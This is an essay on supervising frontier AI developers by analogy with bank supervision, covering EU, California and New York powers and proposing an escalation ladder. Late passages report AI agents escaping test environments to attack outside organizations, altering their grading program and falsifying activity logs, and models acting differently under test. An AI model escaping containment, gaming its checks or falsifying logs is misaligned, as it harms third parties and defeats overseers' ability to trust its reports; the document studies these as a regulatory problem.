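Examiners may not know which old observations still matter. Suppose that in March, when the danger seems modest, they mention that a bank's process for installing security updates is slow, and in June attackers find a way to exploit such delays. The bank had no duty to improve the process, and the examiners were not allowed to track whether it did, so they have to ask again or wait for the next examination, which may be a year away.

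Most of the limits have nothing to do with cybersecurity, so dropping them all would be a broad response to this problem. The agencies could instead let examiners track observations about security and require banks to say whether they have dealt with them. That would be a small burden on a bank, and examiners would know where to look first when a new kind of attack appeared.

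## What regulators can now impose on AI developers

As of December 2026, three laws give officials powers over the companies that build the most capable AI models. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to bank supervision, because the European Commission can demand documents, test a model, require corrections and take the model off the market. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and the state can seek a penalty if they don't. No regulator examines AI developers every year whether or not anything has gone wrong, as the OCC does with banks.

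### The European Commission's powers

The AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Developers of the most powerful ones, called models with systemic risk, must also assess and reduce the dangers those models pose. Only the Commission's AI Office can enforce these rules, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The duties began in August 2025, and the enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026.

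The AI Office starts by holding informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, which the European Commission calls its "first tool of choice." If talking is not enough, it may turn to formal powers and send a request for information. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online text, requires the request to set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

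If the documents don't settle whether a developer is complying, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or through independent experts. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the procedural rules, under which testers may get the source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would record what the testers do, so that the company can't study the tests and prepare for them.

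Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can request that a developer comply with some of its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer of a model with systemic risk can instead offer commitments. The Commission can make these binding and declare that it has no further grounds to act. In an emergency, if the Commission has initial evidence of a breach, it can order interim measures before it opens a case, including keeping a model off the market.

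Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, or ignores one of these requests, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. For a company with turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower ceiling of 1% for withholding information or access, but Article 101 sets the same 3% ceiling for those failures.

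Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer. It generally has five years from the end of the conduct to impose the fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, normally up to a total of ten years. These limits protect companies from very old cases but don't require the Commission to open or finish a case sooner.

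### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. In May, Christoph had recommended sending early requests to every company that had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, arguing that this would make supervision routine instead of a reaction to accidents. The August requests were a step in that direction.

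The AI Office soon turned to two accidents. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organizations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), which cites Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

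In early December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. It was also preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report summarized by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Five months from disclosure to a possible investigation is not slow by banking standards, given the OCC's 180-day target for proposing an action. But by then, OCC examiners would normally have told a bank in writing what it had to fix.

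The investigations may fail because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model's release. Lawyers told reporters that both incidents fall within this exemption, but people familiar with the Commission's plans suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act does cover development to some extent, because a company must notify the Commission once it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models, but this duty doesn't require the company to keep the model contained. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office is like a bank supervisor that can't examine a payment system until customers are using it.

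Staffing is another limit. The AI Office had 145 employees in July, including 34 in its compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team, as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that urged the Commission to use its powers early, said about 35 people work on enforcement. That is roughly one person for each company that received a request in August. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget.

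### California's SB 53

California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), such a developer must do the following:

- publish a framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it every year;
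- publish a report with each new frontier model, summarizing its risk assessments and any work by outside evaluators;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses;
- report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury.

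California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The grounds listed in a California Legislature analysis include a company failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement, and not following its own framework.

The definition of an incident is narrow. Most categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A model that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer therefore might not count. The summer's two incidents may have been reportable under the deception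 category, but too little about them is public to tell.

Lawmakers had considered a stronger bill. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and narrowed several kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, according to the California State Assembly. An earlier Assembly analysis describes a requirement for outside audits starting in 2030 that is not in the enacted law.

A $1 million penalty equals about 18 hours of revenue for the smallest company subject to the strictest duties. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run two weeks of safety tests before each release, and releasing without them would earn it an extra $10 million. Even if it were certain to be caught, one maximum penalty would leave it $9 million ahead. The state could try to count several violations, and a public case might cost the company customers, so the real deterrent is probably larger than $1 million.

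The public can't yet tell how the reporting works in practice. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the first annual summaries, which will combine and anonymize the reports, are due from January 2027, according to ZwillGen.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. Its main duties resemble those in California's law, but developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the bill the legislature first passed. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

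New York also plans an office to oversee large AI developers and publish annual reports. It will sit within the Department of Financial Services, the state agency that closed Signature Bank. Its staff could learn from colleagues who examine banks, but they would not automatically have the same powers. The published agreement on the RAISE Act focuses on what developers disclose.

Federal officials may try to block both state laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order alone can't cancel a state law; that would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

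### A federal order with no steps below it

The strongest action any government took against an AI developer in 2026 used none of these laws. On June 12, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals inside or outside the United States. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to be sure of complying, as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

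The department relied on export-control powers over emerging technologies and on its export regulations (Mayer Brown, 2026). It lifted the order on June 30 (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted to the wrong users (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

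The order shows that the US government can act within a day if it wants to. It also shows the gap between sanctions that Ayres and Braithwaite warned about, because Commerce could cut off a company's newest products but had no formal step for telling the company to fix a weakness within 60 days and then checking the result. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic itself argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law.

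### The powers beside their banking equivalents

| Power | Law | Nearest banking tool | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogue | EU | Supervisory observation | The AI Office can turn to formal powers if talking fails; US examiners can't escalate an observation just because the bank ignored it |
| Request for information | EU | Document request during an examination | The Commission must state its purpose each time |
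| Evaluation of a model | EU | Targeted examination | Needs a reason, such as inadequate documents or a systemic risk |
| Request to comply or reduce a risk | EU | MRA | Ignoring it can itself lead to a fine |
| Binding commitments | EU | Consent order | The developer proposes them; they can end the case |
| Interim measures | EU | Temporary cease-and-desist order | Needs initial evidence of a breach as well as urgency |
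| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | EU | Order limiting a bank's activities | Applies to one model; the company stays in business |
| Fine | EU | Civil money penalty | Up to 3% of annual turnover |
| Published safety framework | California, New York | Safety-and-soundness plan | The company writes it without first being told of a deficiency |
| Summary of internal-use risks | California | Regular report to the supervisor | The company can choose its own reasonable schedule |
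| Civil penalty | California, New York | Civil money penalty | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat in New York |

An EU request for measures is stronger than an MRA in one respect. The EU can fine a developer just for ignoring the request, whereas a US supervisor must prove more than an uncorrected MRA to fine a bank.

### What bank supervisors have that AI regulators lack

Neither the EU nor California requires regular examinations of AI developers, and California's SB 53 gives officials no power to inspect them on site. California officials depend on what developers write and on reports from employees, whom the law protects from retaliation.

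The most important tool the AI Office lacks is an ordinary written finding that the company has to answer. The Office can raise a concern in a dialogue, but the developer has no legal duty to fix it. The preliminary findings that come before a fine are closer to a notice of charges, since they set out a case against the company. A request for measures under Article 93 falls between the two. Articles 91 and 92 require the Commission to set a deadline for handing over information or access, but Article 93 doesn't require one for the correction. The Commission could still set one, which would be wise given how long banking orders can last.

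The rules also have no regular procedure for validation, and no official has to confirm by a certain date that a correction works. The Commission can reopen a closed case if the measures prove ineffective or the developer breaks its commitments, so someone presumably has to check. The Commission appears to have no daily penalty like the European Central Bank's. The procedural rules mention "periodic penalty payments" when they set time limits, but Article 101 gives a ceiling only for fines.

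Suppose an employee tells regulators that a developer's test environment has an unguarded connection to the internet. Bank examiners who found a comparable weakness that met their criteria would issue a matter requiring attention (MRA) and track it until the repair worked. In the EU, if the AI Act covers testing, the AI Office could demand documents, evaluate the model and then request that the developer close the connection. In California, the attorney general could seek a penalty if the company's framework had promised isolated testing. But SB 53 doesn't authorize an order to close the connection, so it could stay open during the case.

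Ratings give banks a reason to cooperate early, and the code of practice gives AI developers a much weaker one. The Commission has said it will place more trust in companies that signed the code and send more information requests to those that didn't. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, and Meta did not. However, companies sign only once, whereas a bank can lose its good rating at any examination.

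### What companies have done on their own

Developers have taken some steps that regulators could not easily have ordered. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published that November, describes what the company changed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must review a model before it moves from research to use inside the company, and again before release. The company also introduced safety cases, which are written, evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough for its next use.

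These stages resemble the approvals a bank supervisor might demand, except that OpenAI decides whether a model passes. The company also decided when to resume training, and no law required an outside official to confirm first that the new containment worked.

Anthropic announced a delay on November 30 without an incident to prompt it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It would also hold back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Smaller-scale research continued. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model of AI progress to estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The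 estimate doesn't count what Anthropic might fix during the delay.

Neither California nor New York could have required these steps. Both can penalize a company for breaking its duties, but SB 53 gives no official the power to halt training, and the RAISE Act's announced powers don't include it either. The Commerce Department could have restricted who used a finished model, but that would not have stopped a company from training one. The European Commission has the best claim to such a power. It could have kept an unsafe model off the EU market, and it might argue that a pause in training is a measure to reduce systemic risk. But that argument would face an objection under the research exemption, and the Commission would normally need an evaluation first, which could hardly have been finished in the eleven days OpenAI's pause lasted.

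SB 53 can make some voluntary promises harder to drop. If OpenAI includes its review stages in its published framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty when the company skips one. A developer under commercial pressure could still legally weaken a promise by rewriting its framework, but it would have to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### Penalties or continuous supervision

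The case for stopping at penalties starts with how little agreement there is on how to develop AI safely. Bank examiners have decades of failed banks to learn from and a fairly settled idea of prudent lending. An AI examiner would often have to invent the standard while applying it, privately and one company at a time, which banks complained about before the 2026 rule. SB 53 avoids this by letting each company describe its own methods in public, where researchers and rivals can criticize them. The AI Office's small staff could also spend their time on documents and miss the main danger, as SVB's far more experienced supervisors did. Giving examiners access to model weights also creates another way for thieves to steal them.

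Companies can also act faster than regulators. OpenAI stopped training without waiting for a regulator to build a case, which might have taken months. A company that needs an official's agreement to change its safety procedures may change them less often.

These are good reasons to be modest about what examiners could do, but the main problem with penalties remains. Officials have to learn of a breach before they can punish it, and much of the risk now arises inside the companies, before a model is released. The public knows about the summer's break-ins largely because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed them. A company that handled a similar event less honestly might never face a penalty, especially if the event caused no injury and therefore fell outside most of California's definition.

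Penalties for breaking a framework also do nothing about a weak framework, because a company that promises little can easily comply. Continuous supervision would let someone outside the company judge whether its promises were enough, and reassess them when the model became more capable. Touzet similarly urged the Commission to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and not to wait for a major incident.

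Voluntary pauses have a different weakness, which is that a company that stops bears all the losses while its competitors keep going. The companies most willing to pause may therefore not be the ones that most need to. OpenAI and Anthropic deserve credit for stopping, but their decisions are weak evidence of what a less cautious developer would do, or of what either company would do if it were losing customers quickly.

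The argument for continuous supervision is therefore strongest for a handful of developers and for their internal work, which outsiders can see least. It is much weaker for a small company adapting a published model, because customers and researchers can test the product themselves. Regular visits would not be enough even for the largest developers. Examiners had been inside SVB and Wells Fargo for years and had seen many of the warning signs, but still waited to act.

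## Designing an escalation ladder for AI developers

Several researchers, and more recently some AI companies, have proposed supervising the most advanced developers roughly as governments supervise banks. Their proposals cover a supervisor's powers in more detail than what would make it use them, even though delay was a major problem at SVB, Signature and Wells Fargo. An escalation ladder for AI developers would need deadlines for officials as well as companies, and restrictions mild enough that officials would be willing to impose them.

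### Published proposals

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) describes an authority that could publicly name developers that broke mandatory safety standards, fine them and bar bad actors from the market. It cites the EU, where supervisors can withdraw a bank's license. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett et al., 2024) recommends broad principles, such as reducing risk to an acceptable level. Regulators would closely watch how each developer met these principles and correct methods that fell short. Some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices.

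*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, by Peter Wills of the research group GovAI, draws most directly on banking. Wills proposes that a legislature forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Supervisors would begin by collecting reports and spreading good practices among developers. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a model and, in extreme cases, revoke a license. Wills argues that this approach suits a technology nobody fully understands, because officials can learn before they write rigid rules.

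Two heads of AI companies have made proposals. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) used aviation as its model. Outside testers would check large models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* cited bank supervisors as a precedent for outside evaluators who work inside a company with employee-like access, and Anthropic committed to admitting them. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the principles Amodei wanted in a US law also included speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

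Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, prefers a body like FINRA, the industry-funded organization that oversees US stockbrokers under a federal agency. Developers would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of deployment in the United States (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Council on Foreign Relations, 2026). In July 2026, the White House was exploring a safety regulator after complaints about recent curbs on new models (PYMNTS, *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models*, 2026).

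Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose the most complete ladder in *Who Can Say No?*. They object that Anthropic's evaluators can look and publish but cannot stop anything. Under their plan, each developer would have an internal team paid from a fund that all participating developers contribute to. The team would take a concern to a named senior person, then to the company's board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. Someone who does not report to the chief executive could stop a training run above a stated size, the release of a model above a stated level of ability, or the use of AI agents outside a sealed test environment.

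Developers would first publish who holds which powers, then sign a contract giving an outsider the power to stop them. A law would follow. Rosenbacke and colleagues, three of whom work on tools for this kind of decision review, note that US banking began the same way. Before the country had a central bank, the New York clearing house examined its member banks when rumors spread, and it could suspend or expel those that failed.

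Those banks had a selfish reason to police one another, since a run on one could spread to the rest. AI developers have less of a selfish reason to do so, and Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a developer facing an expensive stop could leave the contract. In an essay for the Roosevelt Institute on the lessons of financial crises, Steele (2026) accepts that a self-regulatory body could be part of AI regulation but argues that it could never be all of it.

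Congress has enacted none of these plans. Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have signed a voluntary White House accord that promises internal and outside audits, and the administration is considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that legislation had largely stalled but might move once Democrats take control of Congress in January. Amodei's latest proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

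The proposals mostly don't specify how to grade a weakness, how many days a company should get to fix it, or what must happen if the company misses the deadline. The answers below are inferences from the banking cases, except where an author is named.

### What counts as a finding

A finding should concern one weakness that examiners can describe, connect to possible harm and retest. The OCC's five elements (concern, cause, consequence, corrective action and commitment) apply to AI developers almost unchanged. For example, a finding could state that agents in the test environment can reach the internet through a server that nobody monitors. Stating only that the developer's policy on AI agents is out of date would not be enough.

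Findings also have to cover what happens inside the company before release, because the break-ins of summer 2026 began during testing. They could address, for example, whether the company isolates its test environments, protects model weights, monitors the agents it uses for its own work, and can halt a running system.

Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is wary of new AI rules in general but finds rules on training security the least controversial, since much of it is basic hygiene. Security is also a practical place to begin, because an examiner can check whether a server has an internet connection without deciding how to measure a model's intentions.

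For lesser weaknesses, examiners could write an observation and ask the company once whether it has acted. The 2026 rule bars OCC examiners from tracking such comments, but examiners of AI developers should track them, because a flaw that is harmless with this year's model may be dangerous with the next one.

### From financial harm to public harm

AI developers have no equivalent of a capital ratio, so examiners need another way to grade the severity of findings. The US test for banks is based on harm to the bank itself or to the deposit insurance fund. A Federal Reserve official said in a May 2026 speech that supervisors were giving priority to "those matters that lead to a bank's failure." That would be the wrong priority for AI, because a developer could fail to stop thieves from copying its model and stay profitable while other people suffered the damage.

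The test therefore has to count harm to the public, and it can't require that the harm be likely. Suppose examiners find two weaknesses. One has a 60% chance each year of causing a $2 million outage. The other has a 1% chance each year of letting someone steal a model and do $20 billion of damage with it. The average yearly harm is

0.60 × $2 million = $1.2 million for the outage, and

0.01 × $20 billion = $200 million for the theft.

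Only the outage is "likely," but the theft is more than 160 times as costly on average.

The insurance-fund part of the bank test is a better model. It already protects someone other than the bank, and it covers practices that are likely to present a material *risk* of loss, so, read literally, the loss itself can be improbable. An AI law could cover weaknesses that are likely to present a material risk of serious harm to the public. California's legal definition of a catastrophe could define serious harm.

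But nobody knows whether the chance of theft is really 1%. If it were 0.1%, the average harm would still be $20 million, and the ranking would hold. At 0.005%, it would be $1 million, and the outage would matter more. Honest experts could easily disagree by that much. Rather than defend a probability to the company's lawyers, examiners would do better to show a believable route from the weakness to the harm and grade it by the obstacles that remain. The table shows one possible scale, with illustrative deadlines.

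| Grade | Test | Deadline | What follows a missed deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | No believable route to serious public harm at present | None, but the company says once whether it has acted | Examiners look again when a stronger model arrives |
| Finding | The weakness presents a material risk of serious public harm | 90 days, or the next major release if that comes first | A binding order within 14 days |
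| Urgent finding | Someone is already exploiting such a weakness, or the company is about to take a step it cannot reverse | 14 days | A limit on the affected activity, starting the next day |

### Deadlines, waivers and validation

The lead examiner at a company should be able to issue a finding alone. At SVB, supervisors lost months seeking agreement among several offices before they even lowered a rating. A senior official could later withdraw a finding, with written reasons. A mistaken order or limit harms a company much more than a mistaken finding, so a small panel of senior officials should issue orders and limits.

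Private evaluators could supply evidence but should not issue findings. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out that developers now decide whether to give evaluators access, one release at a time and under nondisclosure agreements. An evaluator that depends on a company for future access has a reason to soften its conclusions. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would also keep industry money away from whoever defines "safe" and "tested," and spend it on shared testing tools instead.

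The most important choice is what happens by default when a company misses a deadline. Automatic escalation would sometimes punish a company that was a week late for good reasons, while pure discretion would repeat the slow escalation at Signature Bank. One compromise, suggested by the FDIC's 2023 instruction, is to escalate unless a named official justifies a waiver in writing. Each waiver could expire after 30 days, and only the head of the agency could grant another. The clock would run from the day anyone at the agency first recorded the weakness, so that examiners could not restart it by closing one finding and opening another.

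Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose recording and reviewing a supervisor's decisions not to act, because they say the most familiar failure in banking is holding a power and never using it. Their example is Credit Suisse, which collapsed in 2023. The Swiss supervisor had worried about the bank for years and used many of its supervisory powers, but it did not use the strongest one before the collapse.

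Validation needs its own deadline, since banks have waited months for supervisors to confirm that a repair worked. The company and the examiners could agree on the final test when they agree on the plan. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to medical trials, where researchers write down in advance what will count as success. Testers not paid by the developer would then have 21 days to run the test. If they ran late, the head of the agency would decide whether to lift the limit. Lifting it automatically at the deadline would be simpler, but would reward a company for swamping a small office with paperwork.

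### Limits short of a shutdown

Officials will hesitate to shut down a model that millions of people use, so they need milder limits, such as those in the table.

| Limit on | Example | What it reduces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Only vetted organizations may use the model | Misuse by strangers | Does little about dangers inside the company |
| Deployment | The model runs in fewer places, or without a risky feature | Theft and accidents | Hurts customers who did nothing wrong |
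| Internal use | Agents may not work on the company's own research or security systems | Loss of control during development | Outsiders can hardly see a violation |
| Training | No run may use more computing power than the last | Growth of the danger during repairs | Better methods can make a model stronger without more computing power |

The training limit most resembles Wells Fargo's asset cap, because the developer can continue its current business but can't add to the danger until it has fixed its controls. Computing power is a rougher measure of a model's capability than total assets were of Wells Fargo's size, and it gets rougher as developers find more efficient methods, so officials would have to adjust the limit.

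A limit should also address the weakness that prompted it. A ban on larger training runs would not stop customers from misusing a model, and restricting customers would not fix a leak in a test environment.

### Secrecy, appeal and emergencies

Publishing an uncorrected finding about weak security would show attackers where to look, so findings should stay confidential until the company has corrected them. Orders should be made public because publicity adds pressure to comply. The supervisor could announce each order in outline at once and release the details after the repair. Each quarter, it could also publish the number of overdue findings and the number of waivers it had granted. Rosenbacke and colleagues take the same approach to their decision records, allowing a record's content to be secret but never its existence.

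The supervisor would itself become a target for spies, and Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn that a body with early access to every leading model would be among the most valuable targets in the world. Examiners could reduce the danger by studying weights and source code at the developer's offices and taking no copies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states needing to share confidential safety reports use a secure platform that financial regulators already have.

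A company should be able to appeal quickly to people who did not work on its case. The limit could stay in force during the appeal, as a temporary order against a bank does, if the panel had to decide within about 30 days. A limit that lasted through a year of litigation would punish a company that turned out to be right.

Officials need to be able to skip the early steps in an emergency, because a 14-day deadline is useless if agents are already attacking outside systems. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a short emergency stop that only the independent body can extend. An expiry date matters because without one, an order can last until officials choose to lift it, as the Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic did. An emergency power is also the easiest to abuse against a company that officials dislike. Amodei would limit the power to block a release to his four risks and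 add protections against political favoritism. Requiring officials to give the company a written statement of the evidence within a day or two would also help.

### One weakness from finding to release

A hypothetical developer runs its best model in nine data centers. In January 2028, examiners learn that about 400 employees have accounts that can copy the model's weights, and that nothing would block a file as large as the weights from leaving the data centers. Anyone who stole the weights could remove the model's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks.

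| Date | What happens | Where someone uses discretion |
|---|---|---|
| February 1 | The lead examiner issues a finding with a 90-day deadline | She decides that it is not urgent |
| February 15 | The company's plan is due and arrives on time; staff begin checking all large transfers by hand | Examiners judge the plan adequate and agree on the final test |
| May 1 | The deadline passes with four data centers repaired | An official refuses a waiver |
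| May 15 | The panel issues a binding order with a new deadline of June 14 | The panel chooses the limit that will follow |
| June 15 | Two data centers are still unrepaired, and the company has to remove the model from them | None, because the order already settled this |
| July 14 | Testers copy a dummy file out through a forgotten backup account | Testers decide how hard to try |
| July 28 | The company passes a second test and may use all nine data centers again | The panel accepts the result |

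The company planned no major release before May, so it got the full 90 days. The binding order came 104 days after the finding. In the earlier example of a bank with outdated servers, the same step took about seventeen months.

The limit puts pressure on the company because it costs money every day. Suppose the company earns $20 billion a year and the two data centers provide 20% of its capacity. If sales fell in proportion, it would lose about $11 million a day, or roughly $470 million by July 28. The daily loss would be about a hundred times the daily penalty that the ECB charged Crédit Agricole. That might be out of proportion to the danger, so the panel needs some discretion in setting the limit. The panel did not ban new releases, since a thief can steal an unreleased model just as easily.

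The examiner's grading of the finding on February 1 mattered most. If she had called it urgent, the limit could have begun on February 16, four months earlier. She had seen no attempted theft, and the manual checks offered some protection. But nobody can recover stolen weights, so a stricter grade would have been defensible too. Deadlines and default steps reduce discretion once a finding exists, but they do little about how examiners grade it or whether they notice the weakness at all.

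The failed test in July also shows why the company's word isn't enough, since by then the company believed it had finished and its records showed that it had.

### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

AI developers change much faster than banks. Anthropic released seven models in 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in May, Opus 4.1 in August, Sonnet 4.5 in September, Haiku 4.5 in October and Opus 4.5 in November. At banks, 72% of OCC findings closed within two years. If a finding against Anthropic took 12 to 18 months to close, the company would release seven to ten models in that time at its 2025 pace. Successive models may also differ more in ability than they used to, since Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer.

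Findings should therefore address a company's controls wherever possible, so that they don't lapse when the company replaces a model. Some deadlines should be tied to the next release instead of a calendar date. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the unresolved questions that pass from one model to the next "review debt." They propose that each developer publish how long a model took to build and how long independent reviewers took to check it. A growing gap between the two would be a warning sign, though the length of a review doesn't establish its quality.

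Bank examiners can also appeal to generally accepted standards of prudent operation, but AI has few such standards. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note that there is no settled science of testing advanced models and that systems change between measurements. An examiner could hold a company to its own published promises or to the best practice among its rivals. That would catch a careless developer but miss a danger that all developers overlook. For now, findings on security and access are much easier to justify than findings about whether a model has good values.

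Because there are few AI developers, a supervisor could assign a dedicated team to each one, which no agency could do for thousands of banks. But there will be too few troubled developers to test whether fixed triggers come too late, as GAO did by studying 569 troubled banks. Limiting one of five companies also shifts business to the other four, so some people will see every decision as political.

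Examining even a handful of companies would take many examiners. A bank examination can occupy a team of up to a dozen for six to twelve weeks, according to the Systemic Risk Centre (2025). Four examinations a year at each of five developers, with full teams, would take 1,440 to 2,880 person-weeks. At 46 working weeks a year, that is 31 to 63 full-time examiners. The EU's AI Office has only about 35 people working on enforcement. Smaller teams could do some of the work, and AI tools could help them read logs, but qualified examiners would be hard to hire because the people who understand these systems best can earn far more at the companies they would examine.

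The comparison with banks is weakest on who bears the harm. When a bank fails, its owners lose their money before the insurance fund pays anything, so they have some reason to fix a weakness without pressure. Much of the damage from a stolen or runaway model would fall on people who never dealt with the developer. Compulsory insurance might make the company bear some of that cost, but Lorica doubts that insurers could price risks with so little history. Until they can, the incentive has to come from a limit that costs the company money while it delays.

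Another problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Bank examiners only have to worry about bankers hiding a bad loan, while in AI the model itself can hide a problem. In the OpenAI incident, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, AI agents altered the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. If a model passes the agreed test, it may have changed its behavior, or it may only have recognized the test.

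Validating a fix is harder when the finding concerns a model's behavior. Examiners can't confirm that a model has stopped deceiving its testers the way they can confirm that an account no longer copies weights. They could compare the model's behavior in tests with records of ordinary use kept by a separate system, and require barriers that hold even if the model misbehaves. For some findings about behavior, "reduced" may be the most an examiner can honestly write, and the limit would then depend on the barriers alone.

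### Objections and replies

Banks would recognize the complaint about paperwork. PwC's *Reimagining the bank examination process* (2025) points out that extensive supervision before the 2023 bank failures did not deal with the risks that caused them. An AI supervisor could repeat this by demanding policies, committees and progress reports while a real flaw went unfixed. The best protection is to ask for a test result wherever a test is possible, as in the example above. Supervisors could also limit each company to perhaps ten open findings and drop a minor one before adding an eleventh. This cap might hide problems at a company with many serious flaws, so urgent findings should not count toward it.

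Some researchers will object, correctly, that findings and reviews slow useful work, including work on safety. If each of seven models a year spent 30 days in review, some model would be waiting for up to 210 days of the year. But a limit on one activity leaves the rest of the company free to work, and even Lorica considers short delays to complete safety testing a reasonable compromise. A stronger objection is that a US ladder would not bind a Chinese developer, so a long limit could make an American company lose its lead. This is a good reason to keep limits narrow and validation quick, but weights still need protection, because a foreign rival would gain far more from stealing a model than from a few weeks' delay.

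Examiners may be captured because they grow too friendly with the companies or hope to work for them. Wills considers this a particular danger where companies pay much higher salaries than governments. Fixed terms, a waiting period before an examiner can join a developer, and public counts of waivers would help, but the waiting period would also make hiring harder by deterring the experts the supervisor needs.

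The companies may also shape the rules to keep out smaller rivals. When Amodei published his June plan, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Applying the ladder only to the most capable models would spare most small companies until they built something comparable. They would then face the same fixed costs as larger companies, with less revenue. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest shared supervisory services to reduce this disadvantage, but don't expect these services to eliminate it.

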